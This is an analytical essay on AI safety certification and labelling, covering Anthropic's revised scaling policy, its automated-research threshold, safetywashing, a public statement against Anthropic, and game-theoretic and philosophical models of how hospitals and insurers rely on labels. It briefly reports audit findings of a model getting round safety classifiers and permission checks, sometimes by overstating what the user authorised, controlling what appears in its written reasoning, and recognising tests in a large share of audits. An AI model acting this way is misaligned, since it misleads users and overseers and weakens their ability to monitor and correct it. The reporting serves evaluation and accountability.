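Anthropic still promises to delay in two circumstances. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, in which case it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether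 either circumstance applies. Neither promise applies in the ordinary case, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, although Anthropic says it would still consider pausing.

Many people had understood the earlier policy as an unconditional promise to pause. The employee who led the rewrite points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if competitors did not adopt similar ones. But the employee accepts that it was easy to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

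The reservation was in the text, so a lawyer could say that Anthropic had kept its word. That defence would do little to satisfy someone who had joined the company because of the policy. American consumer law favours the audience in similar disputes about advertising, because the test is what a reasonable customer would have understood.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, is more favourable. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It also values the new risk reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

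### A threshold that Anthropic had and had not met

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet its threshold for automating AI research, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its sale of shares, it told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the documents and concludes that these apparently contradictory statements can both be true.

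Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to that. The other is to observe or expect AI progress at double the normal pace, with automation plausibly a large part of the reason and even greater acceleration seeming likely to follow. Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models.

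Here, "doubling" the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one, not doubling each researcher's output. Suppose that in a normal year companies use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Fitting two such years into one would make it grow 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18.

Anthropic changed the threshold twice in the months before declaring that the company had met it. In April, it clarified what "doubling" meant. In July, it decided that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The threshold's name stayed the same, so a reader who learned what it meant in February might not have noticed the changes.

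Outsiders could check only part of the reasoning. The evaluator METR, which saw an unredacted section of Anthropic's August report, calculated from the company's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but added that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. The November determination depends on forecasts, some of which Anthropic has withheld because they might help competitors.

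Meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop training. It plans to log and analyse all critical work on AI development, carry out ambitious security research, and let at least one outside expert review its reports on these efforts. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on Anthropic's news or policy pages. An investor who read the filing could therefore have learned of the determination before a customer who read only the system card.

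### "Aligned" as a ranking and "safe" as a verdict

Release documents usually describe a model's alignment by comparing it with other models. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on overall misaligned behaviour in its automated audit. In this audit, AI systems put each model through many simulated situations and score its behaviour.

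The overall ranking combines changes in opposite directions. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to help with misuse and to accept users' unproven claims that they had permission. But it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task. The first change matters most to a company that lets strangers write to the model, and the second to one that gives it long unsupervised jobs, so neither company can choose well from the ranking alone.

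Anthropic also reported that, during real use inside the company, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic also found the model unusually good at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning, and treated this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

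"Safe" appears more often as a verdict. In the June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had "made" Fable 5 safe for general use, where "made" refers to the added safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is plainer, stating that Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, "which allows us to make it available to all users". A customer can see from this that Anthropic made the decision and based it on the safeguards.

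Anthropic gives specialists a series of linked claims, each with its own likelihood, instead of a single verdict. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), it argues that severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has detected is "very unlikely". It considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment does exist. Its low estimate of overall risk therefore depends heavily on the first claim.

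Anthropic supports that claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, the training it used, and its tests of the finished models. It is less confident in each argument than in the conclusion. This is reasonable if the arguments have unrelated weaknesses. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being unsound. If the weaknesses are independent, the chance that all four are unsound is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If one mistake would undermine them all, the chance is still 20%. A model that recognises tests could weaken at least two of the arguments, the one based on tests of the finished models and the one based on earlier models, which may also have recognised tests. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

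### When a better safety score comes from a more capable model

A model can also score better on safety tests simply because it is more capable. Researchers including Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, investigated this in 2024. *Safetywashing* defines its title as misrepresenting improvements in capability as advances in safety.

They gathered the scores of dozens of language models on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined each model's results into one capability score. To choose the weights, they used a statistical method that finds the combination of tests accounting for the most variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. For n models, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the usual measure is:

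ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

Spearman's ρ is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. If a safety ranking and a capability ranking of five models differ only in the order of the top two, ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A developer that moved up a safety ranking this similar to the capability ranking would mostly have shown that its model had become more capable.

Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with both capability and the computing power used in training. One was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A model that knows more facts is likely to do better on it, whether or not its developer has done any safety research. Some tests of social bias were less closely related to capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse, because they knew more. The researchers proposed that AI safety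 research concentrate on goals that are measurably distinct from general progress.

A safety improvement can be real even if it comes from greater capability. A medical assistant that makes fewer dosing mistakes because it is better at arithmetic will injure fewer patients. The study's criticism is stronger as an objection to developers taking credit for such improvements. If a score would have risen anyway, a developer can't cite the rise as evidence that it invests in safety. The correlations describe models from 2024 or earlier, so they may not hold for today's models.

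Scores can also rise because newer models recognise more of the tests. Anthropic reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) discusses these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made it better or worse.

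The missing information could reverse a comparison. Suppose, using an invented figure, that both models misbehave in 4% of the situations they take to be real, and never when they act on the belief that they are being tested. Mythos 5.1 would then misbehave in 2.6% of its audit situations (4% × 0.65) and Mythos 5.2 in about 2.3% (4% × 0.57). The newer model's rate would be about an eighth lower, even though it was no better aligned in real use. Awareness of being tested might instead make a model careless, and the audit would then make it look worse than it is.

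### What experiments on AI labels have measured

Few customers read system cards, and a certification label is meant to make reading them unnecessary. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) examines how ordinary people respond to such a label. It draws on interviews with 12 people and a census-representative survey of 302 others, which covered both low-stakes and high-stakes uses of AI.

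The label increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations, with a stronger effect when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could more easily address people's worries about privacy and data protection than their worries about the AI's performance.

The survey measured trust and willingness to use AI, but not whether people understood what the label covered. Someone who believed that an auditor had tested every answer could have given the same reply as someone who knew that the auditor had checked the company's privacy procedures. The label's stronger effect in high-stakes situations is therefore encouraging only if the label deserves the trust, because mistakes do the most harm there.

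A later experiment, *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski and colleagues, 2024), however, found that seals generally did not increase trust in an AI system, except when participants already trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted verification, but they understood seals for verification the least, so people may be most likely to misread these seals.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews with practitioners about labels, similar to the European Union's energy labels, that show an AI model's performance and resource use. The practitioners liked the labels' simplicity but misunderstood some of what they saw. They disagreed about whether companies should be allowed to certify themselves. The interviews are useful evidence about label design, but these labels didn't concern safety, and interviews can't establish how often the public would misread them.

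An experiment on whether people understand what a label covers would need questions with right answers. Researchers could show people a label like AIUC-1 and ask whether the auditor had tested the version they would be using, whether the vendor could change the product afterwards, and whether a certified agent could still leak their data, then check the answers against the certificate. Without such questions, researchers who found that a label increased trust couldn't tell whether it was useful or like the TRUSTe seal, which was more common on untrustworthy websites than on trustworthy ones.

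### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of public figures declared in *The MisAnthropic Statement* that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". No certifier had granted Anthropic that label. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

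The signers included the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the founders of groups that want to pause AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hendrycks saying that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Some signers run AI companies, so they have a stake in the issue.

The statement's main complaint is that Anthropic is hurrying to be first with self-improving AI, even though the company itself warns that people might lose control of such systems and that a few might gain too much power from them. The statement also accuses Anthropic of using its safety reputation to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center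 for AI Safety presents the statement as a challenge to this branding. According to Constantin, the Center also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, a more specific charge than the statement's claim about lobbying.

The charge about pledges is partly right, since Anthropic did drop its general commitment not to proceed without adequate safeguards. The word "quietly" is harder to defend, because Anthropic announced the new policy, published both versions and recorded the changes. "Quietly" would better fit the November decision about automated research, which Anthropic disclosed in a long financial document, but that decision was a finding about its progress, not a weaker pledge.

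The signers apply "safe" to a company. Someone could agree with them and still accept that Fable 5.2 is safe enough for the public, because the danger they describe comes mainly from systems that Anthropic may build later. They also don't say that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors. They accuse its rivals of joining the same race, but single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". A hurried reader could easily mistake this criticism for advice to buy from a competitor.

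The statement's signers don't name a standard that a safe AI company would have to meet, or say what Anthropic could do to meet it. They also had no power to change the company's legal position, and could only try to persuade people who had relied on its reputation. A certifier can stop a sale by withdrawing a certificate, because others have agreed to act on the certificate. Anthropic could still sell the same models and shares after the statement, and its share offering raised more than $81 billion.

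Anthropic's published position answers part of the criticism, and it acknowledges the danger. The Irish Times' *Anthropic says its AI technology 'could pose catastrophic or existential risk'* (2026) reports that the company gave investors this warning in its prospectus. Anthropic defends continuing by arguing in its policy that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe. The signers would reply that every company in a race can make this argument. Anthropic could answer that the argument is still sound if the others would continue, and nobody can test whether they would unless a company is willing to stop.

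Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic did slow down. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei postponed the first stage of training for the next model by at least six weeks to allow time to improve its alignment and the security of the company's models. He also moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that he wanted to hold Anthropic to a "higher standard of safety".

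News organisations described the decision differently. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reported a delay in training, but Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company could do either without the other, and the difference would matter to a customer waiting for the next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety researchers and campaigners, and that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have taken the delay as evidence of a safer company, or they may have been relieved that it was not longer.

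## Does a label work only if everyone means the same by it?

People who use a certification label have to coordinate with each other, whereas journalists, customers and investors could each act on their own reading of Anthropic's delay. If a hospital installs a certified dosing system and its insurer does not accept the certificate, the hospital is running the system without insurance.

The hospital and the insurer may well mean different things by "safe". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) reports that even specialists define the word in many ways, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds the same confusion over "alignment" and "control".

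Whether such differences matter depends on what "meaning the same" involves. The hospital and the insurer could share any of four things:

- A concept of safety: they agree on what would make a dosing system safe.
- Knowledge of the base rule: both know that a system is "certified safe" if it passes test suite T under an accredited auditor.
- Knowledge of the status rule: both know what follows from the label, for instance that hospitals may buy the system.
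- Expectations: each expects the other to act on the label.

Someone can understand one aspect of a label without understanding the others. A hospital might know the test in detail but not know whether any insurer honours the certificate, while an insurer might honour it without having looked at the test.

### Do people have to accept a label, or only go along with it?

Searle holds that a status, like the boundary marked by his worn-down wall, exists only as long as people collectively accept it. They can accept it for different reasons, and he counts grudging acceptance too. A hospital that thinks the tests are silly but complies anyway would therefore count as accepting the label.

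In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis argued that a regularity such as driving on the right is a convention if people conform to it, expect others to conform, prefer to conform as long as others do, and all of this is common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. This requirement matters because a doubt about what the other side knows can stop people from relying on a label even if both sides are well informed about it. Suppose the hospital and the insurer both know all about the label, but the insurer wrongly believes that the hospital has never heard of it. The insurer won't bother to offer a policy for certified systems, and if the hospital guesses this, it won't buy a certified system.

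Hindriks (2021), in *Institutions and their strength*, drops the requirement of common knowledge. He also thinks that requiring people to accept a rule is too demanding, and distinguishes acceptance from acknowledgement. Someone who accepts a rule believes that people ought to follow it, whereas someone who merely acknowledges it believes that others think so. His example is a man who finds it silly to greet acquaintances in the supermarket but knows that he is supposed to. The rule would still be in force even if everyone in town privately agreed with him and wrongly believed that the others did not.

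Purchasing managers could be in the same position with a safety label. Each may consider test suite T worthless but insist on the certificate because they assume the others respect it. Every purchase in the country would then depend on a label that none of the managers believes in. So a label can influence what people do even when they disagree about safety or are wrong about one another's opinions.

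Such a label would also be hard to get rid of. Hindriks discusses an imaginary society, Chastia, whose members behave chastely and condemn anyone who doesn't, though each would secretly prefer to misbehave if the others did. He disagrees with another philosopher's suggestion that the norm could easily collapse once people learned one another's preferences, because knowing what others would like to do is different from expecting them to do it. Footbinding in China lasted almost a thousand years, but it ended within a generation after families formed societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. A government can sometimes change expectations faster. In 1967, after an information campaign, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in less than a day. Even if a survey showed that no hospital trusted T, each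 hospital would still need the certificate as long as insurers asked for it. Hospitals and insurers would have to commit to a replacement together, or a regulator would have to set a date for the switch.

Hindriks focuses mainly on weak institutions, in which a rule is in force but people often break it. He measures strength in two ways because people break rules for different reasons. Where everyone gains by doing the same thing, such as driving on the same side of the road, he divides the conformity people expect by the tipping point, the level of conformity at which they would switch to another practice. Where people are tempted to cheat, he divides the weight they give the rule by the weight needed to overcome the temptation. In his example, students gain 20 from cheating in an exam and 10 from honesty, so the rule must weigh about 10. If fear of punishment contributes 4 and conscience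 2, the rule's strength is 0.6 and many students cheat. If conscience contributes 8 instead, the strength is 1.2 and they comply.

Certification involves both problems. The hospital and the insurer gain by coordinating, and better information helps them do it. A vendor that could save money by removing a safeguard is in the students' position. The managers of PIP, the breast implant maker, knew they were not using the gel described in their dossier, so a clearer shared meaning of the label would not have stopped them.

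### Who needs to know the test?

Most people who rely on a label have never read the standard behind it. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argues that much of language works this way. He admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech, but he still means elms when he says "elm" because other speakers can tell the difference. Similarly, people wear and sell gold rings without being able to test for gold, because they rely on others in the community who can. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. He compares such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use.

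Philosophers disagree about whether experts settle what an ordinary speaker's words mean or only supply facts that the speaker lacks. Either way, the nurse who uses the dosing system does not need to know what is in T. A few people can know the base rule for everyone, as long as everyone else can reach them.

In Putnam's gold example, sellers don't need their own test for gold if fakes are uncommon and anyone in doubt can easily consult an expert. TRUSTe's privacy seal failed the first condition because it was more common on untrustworthy websites than on trustworthy ones. Any certification scheme that keeps its audit reports confidential and doesn't let people consult its auditors fails the second.

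Chemists agree about what gold is, but a nurse who asks what "safe" means may get different answers from a safety engineer and an alignment researcher. An auditor may give her a precise answer that doesn't address her question, because the auditor can tell her whether the system passed a test, and she wanted to know whether it would hurt her patients.

### Cooperating without agreeing

Groups can work together for decades while understanding the same things differently. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley from 1907 to 1939. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about evolution and habitats. The museum also depended on its founder, the amateur naturalist Annie Alexander, and on amateur collectors, hired hands and university administrators, who had purposes of their own. Star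 and Griesemer conclude that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation". A species or a habitat could serve as a "boundary object", flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, argues that AI safety is a boundary object too. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counted discrimination among the harms that a safe system avoids, while SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, focused on mass casualties and enormous financial losses. A model could meet one standard and fail the other. Yet both camps used the same word, and a presidential order of October 2023 could use it to cover civil rights, jobs and biological weapons. Wang wants the definition to stay open to challenge, and cites Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, who asked whether explicit deepfakes made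 by an abusive partner are not an "existential" threat to the woman in them.

A president can list everyone's concerns side by side under the word "safety", but a certifier has to say yes or no to a particular system. If the system is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe but rejects women's job applications, the certifier must decide whether that discrimination makes it unsafe, a question everyone else could postpone by leaving "safety" undefined.

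Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success to standard methods as well as boundary objects. Grinnell gave everyone exact rules for collecting, preserving and describing specimens. Scientists could use any specimen collected this way, whatever the collector thought it was for. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) repeats a complaint that "boundary object" has become a catch-all term, detached from the idea of standard methods. It also notes that audits of AI for legal compliance have few established standard practices. AI labels are therefore flexible terms without rules like Grinnell's to support them. If the museum is a good guide, a hospital and an insurer can manage without a common theory of safety, but they need a common record of which version the auditor tested, how and when.

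### Following a public verdict that you partly disagree with

*What is Law?*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast (2011), models how people who privately disagree about what counts as wrong can still coordinate to punish it. Two buyers deal with a seller who sometimes has a chance to deliver something inferior. With no police or bailiffs, the buyers can deter the seller only by boycotting him together. Each has her own idea of what counts as a bad delivery, which the other can't fully know. They can still coordinate if a public body, such as a merchants' guild, classifies deliveries as wrongful or not. Each buyer then joins a boycott whenever the guild finds a wrong, even if the other buyer was the victim, because staying out would destroy the threat that protects her too.

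A buyer will do this only if the guild's verdicts match her own judgement often enough. Some invented numbers that fit the model show how often that is. Suppose a good delivery is worth 10, the price is 6, and one delivery in five is bad and worth nothing. Without boycotts, a buyer earns 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2 per period on average. Let r be the share of the deliveries she considers bad that the guild would also condemn. A credible threat prevents these deliveries, which adds 0.2 × 10 × r = 2r to each later period. Joining the boycott costs her one period of trade, worth 2. If she values each period at 90% of the one before it, all later periods together count nine times as much as the present one. Joining therefore pays if

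9 × 2r > 2, or r > 1/9

The buyer who starts the boycott needs more agreement, because she gives up two periods of trade and can't be sure that the other buyer will follow. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the other buyer will, r must be at least 0.47.

So a buyer may sensibly support a guild that ignores most of her complaints, because she would otherwise have no protection. A hospital might likewise support a label that covers only part of what the hospital means by "safe".

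Buyers must agree on what the guild has decided, even if they think the decision is wrong. In the model, a buyer who doesn't join a boycott reveals that she no longer supports the system, and cooperation ends. If she had only read the ruling differently, the other buyer could not tell her mistake from a defection. Hadfield and Weingast expect "potentially sharp" limits on how much of this ambiguity the system can withstand, though they have not proved this. They suggest that this is why established legal systems generally have a single supreme court. The body that settles doubtful cases should also be neutral, stable and open to arguments from people whose situation it did not foresee.

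Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, adds that such a body has authority only because everybody knows that everybody else will consult it. People therefore need common knowledge, in Lewis's sense, of who decides, but they can go on disagreeing about what safety is. Hadfield is criticising attempts to align AI with a written constitution alone. She argues that phrases such as "due process" are deliberately general, so institutions must settle what they cover. The same is true of a certification standard that requires "appropriate" safeguards.

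### When does it stop paying to rely on a label?

A small game between the hospital and its insurer shows when differences in meaning begin to matter. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. It relies on the label if it installs certified systems without testing them itself. The insurer relies on the label if it covers certified systems without inspecting them. The numbers are illustrative, and each cell lists the hospital's outcome first.

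| | Insurer relies | Insurer does not rely |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital relies** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Hospital does not rely** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If a hospital and an insurer both rely on the label, each saves the cost of an examination. If only the hospital relies on it, nobody will insure its system, and if only the insurer does, nobody will buy its policy. The game has two equilibria, one in which both rely on the label and one in which neither does.

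Which of them comes about depends on expectations. Suppose the hospital can choose among many insurers and expects a share p of them to honour the label. Relying on the label is worth 2p on average and not relying is worth 1, so the tipping point is one half. If the hospital expects four insurers in five to honour the label, the label's strength on Hindriks's measure is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. This calculation does not depend on what either side means by "safe".

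It enters when something goes wrong. Count each system that the hospital installs as one case. Suppose that in a share q of cases, the hospital and the insurer end up disputing what the certificate covered, and that each dispute costs the hospital L. If the insurer relies, the hospital also does better by relying as long as

2(1 − q) − Lq > 1, or q < 1/(2 + L)

With L = 8, the limit is 0.1, so the label is worth relying on only if fewer than one case in ten leads to a dispute. With L = 98, the limit falls to 0.01, so the two sides have to agree more closely when a failure can do more damage.

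Disputes weaken the label even before they reach the limit. If L is 8 and q is 0.05, relying together is worth 1.5 to the hospital instead of 2. The tipping point rises from one half to two thirds, and the label's strength falls from 1.6 to 1.2. At q = 0.08 the tipping point is five sixths, so a hospital that expects four in five insurers to honour the label would stop relying on it.

This assumes that the hospital knows q, which it can learn only from disputes, most of which follow accidents. Suppose q is really 0.12. Relying on the label is then worth 0.8, and the hospital would be better off ignoring it. But the chance that the hospital installs five systems without a dispute is 0.88⁵, or about 53%. A lucky hospital keeps relying on the label, and other hospitals see this and conclude that the label works.

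A label can therefore be stable without serving its purpose. It is stable if nobody expects to do better by ignoring it, and it serves its purpose if the people who rely on it are actually better off than they would be without it. Lizzeri's uninformative label, which almost every seller buys, is stable too. Hindriks remarks that an institution's strength is a fault when the institution does harm.

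One critic of Ásta's theory of conferred status points out that some social facts don't depend on anyone recognizing them. A person is a permanent resident only if some authority treats her as one, but a recession can begin before anyone notices it. Similarly, someone's economic position can limit her life even if nobody has classified it. Certification is like permanent residence, because a certifier has to grant it. But if hospitals and insurers take a certificate to cover different things, that mismatch is more like a recession, because it can affect every contract in a market before the first claim reveals it.

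Companies do misjudge their insurance in this way. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that most companies have not bought AI insurance and that many have lost the AI cover they once had because insurers are adding exclusions. Kenneally's company sells insurers evidence about AI risks, so she benefits from the alarm, but others describe similar confusion. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that the risk from AI agents is largely unpriced, with some policies not mentioning AI ("silent" coverage) and a growing number excluding it. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports a warning from John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". All three accounts concern the wording of policies, and it is unknown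 how often companies misread certificates in the same way.

Vendors already present certification and insurance together. In Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, a founder of ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says the certification gives its partners "the security framework and AI insurance coverage they need". A partner would still have to find out whose losses the policy covers. In a report, AIUC, which sells such insurance, expects disputes over which policy should pay when an agent causes harm. According to Insurance Business' summary of the report, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the business using the agent may blame the developer, and the developer may answer that the business set it up wrongly.

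### The case for a shared meaning

A label can work without a shared concept of safety as long as the cases are routine, but the best arguments for a shared concept come from unusual cases.

New kinds of system are one example. Suppose a vendor changes its dosing system so that it keeps learning from each ward's prescriptions. The hospital takes "certified safe" to mean that the system passed T, which it did. The insurer takes it to mean that the system behaves as it did during the tests, which nobody can now promise. The two had agreed about every earlier system, so neither had reason to suspect a difference. The scheme owner could add a clause about systems that learn, but it can't foresee everything that vendors will build. People usually extend a rule to a new case by asking what the rule is for, so they will reach different results unless they roughly agree on its purpose.

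Differences over what a label means matter more in disputes after harm, because a court has to choose between two readings of the certificate and justify its choice. In the PIP litigation, a German appeal court and the EU's highest court disagreed even about whether certification existed to protect patients.

To improve its standard, a scheme owner has to know what the old one failed to do. If half its committee thinks T missed injuries and the other half thinks it missed unequal treatment, they can't agree on whether a new version is better. Writing a common definition may not be enough. Like the researchers Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe, a committee could unanimously endorse a broad definition, use narrower ones in practice, and then argue over each test. *AI Security Priorities* nevertheless recommends a standard taxonomy, which would at least show when two people use one word for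 different things.

These arguments show that some people need a shared understanding of safety, but the nurse does not. Those who write, interpret and revise the standard need to agree on its purpose closely enough to argue about it productively. Relying parties need to know the part of the status rule that applies to them, since a hospital that doesn't know what it may do with a certified system can't act on the certificate. They also need reasonably accurate expectations of one another. How much of the base rule they should know depends on how much a misunderstanding would harm them.

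### How to have fewer disputes

Scope statements are the obvious remedy. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, points out that a school and a hospital can accept very different harms. In the game, a scope statement that cut the share of disputed cases from 0.12 to 0.06 would raise the value of relying from 0.8 to 1.4. Part of this gain comes from turning doubtful cases into excluded ones. If the certificate plainly excludes children, the hospital has nothing to dispute with its insurer after a child's overdose, but the exclusion does not prevent the overdose. The hospital benefits only if it reads the exclusion in time and tests the system on children's doses itself.

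Graded levels let people who tolerate different amounts of risk use the same scheme. An insurer might cover any system at level 2, while a hospital might insist on level 3 for intensive care. Levels are less useful when people care about different hazards. If the hospital fears overdoses and the insurer fears stolen records, they need two scales, since a single number would hide their disagreement.

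A certifier could also have a third verdict besides pass and fail. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes one for chatbots that answer contested public questions. In his example, a citizen asks whether a minister is corrupt. The declared standard counts a payment as serious only from $500,000, and the records place its value between $300,000 and $800,000, so the chatbot must answer "Undetermined". Later documents narrow the range to between $760,000 and $840,000, and the payment then counts as serious. For every definite answer, a certificate records the standard, the threshold and the state of the evidence at the time. Jülich calls the certificate a boundary object, because engineers can check the calculation while citizens ask why the threshold is $500,000.

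For AI labels, an "undetermined" verdict would distinguish systems that failed a test from systems that testers could not judge from it, such as a model that may have recognised that it was being tested. Recording the threshold would also let a hospital object to the pass mark without rejecting the results. Vendors would probably avoid a scheme that often gave an "undetermined" verdict, even if the verdict was justified.

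Public registers shape what people expect of one another, because everyone can see the same verdict and can see that others see it. This is close to what Lewis required. A register could also show when a certificate has been downgraded, and Brundage and colleagues want downgrades to happen automatically after an important change. One practitioner interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* wanted something centralised so that companies could not all invent their own labels. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that most AI assessments never become signals that buyers and the public can act on, and names one exception, the Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label. But a register publishes verdicts without explaining them. If people misread a label, a register that shows how many companies hold it will make them more confident in their mistake.

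The scheme could deal with the disputes directly by appointing one body to rule on what its label covers, preferably before an accident, and to publish its rulings so that hospitals and insurers could read the same answer. Hadfield and Weingast's model suggests that this body should have no stake in the outcome. AIUC would be badly placed to interpret its own label, because after an accident, an insurer that also interpreted the certificate would sometimes be deciding whether it had to pay. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", and it may well do so before an accident.

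An interpreter could also measure disagreement before anyone gets hurt. Brundage and colleagues use "inter-rater reliability" for how consistently different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. To apply the idea to relying parties, the interpreter could describe twenty invented accidents to a group of hospitals and insurers and ask whether the certificate covered what went wrong in each. If they disagreed about ten of the twenty, and one installation in ten had an accident, the share of installations that led to a dispute would be about 0.05. That is half the hospital's limit if a dispute costs 8, and five times the limit if it costs 98.
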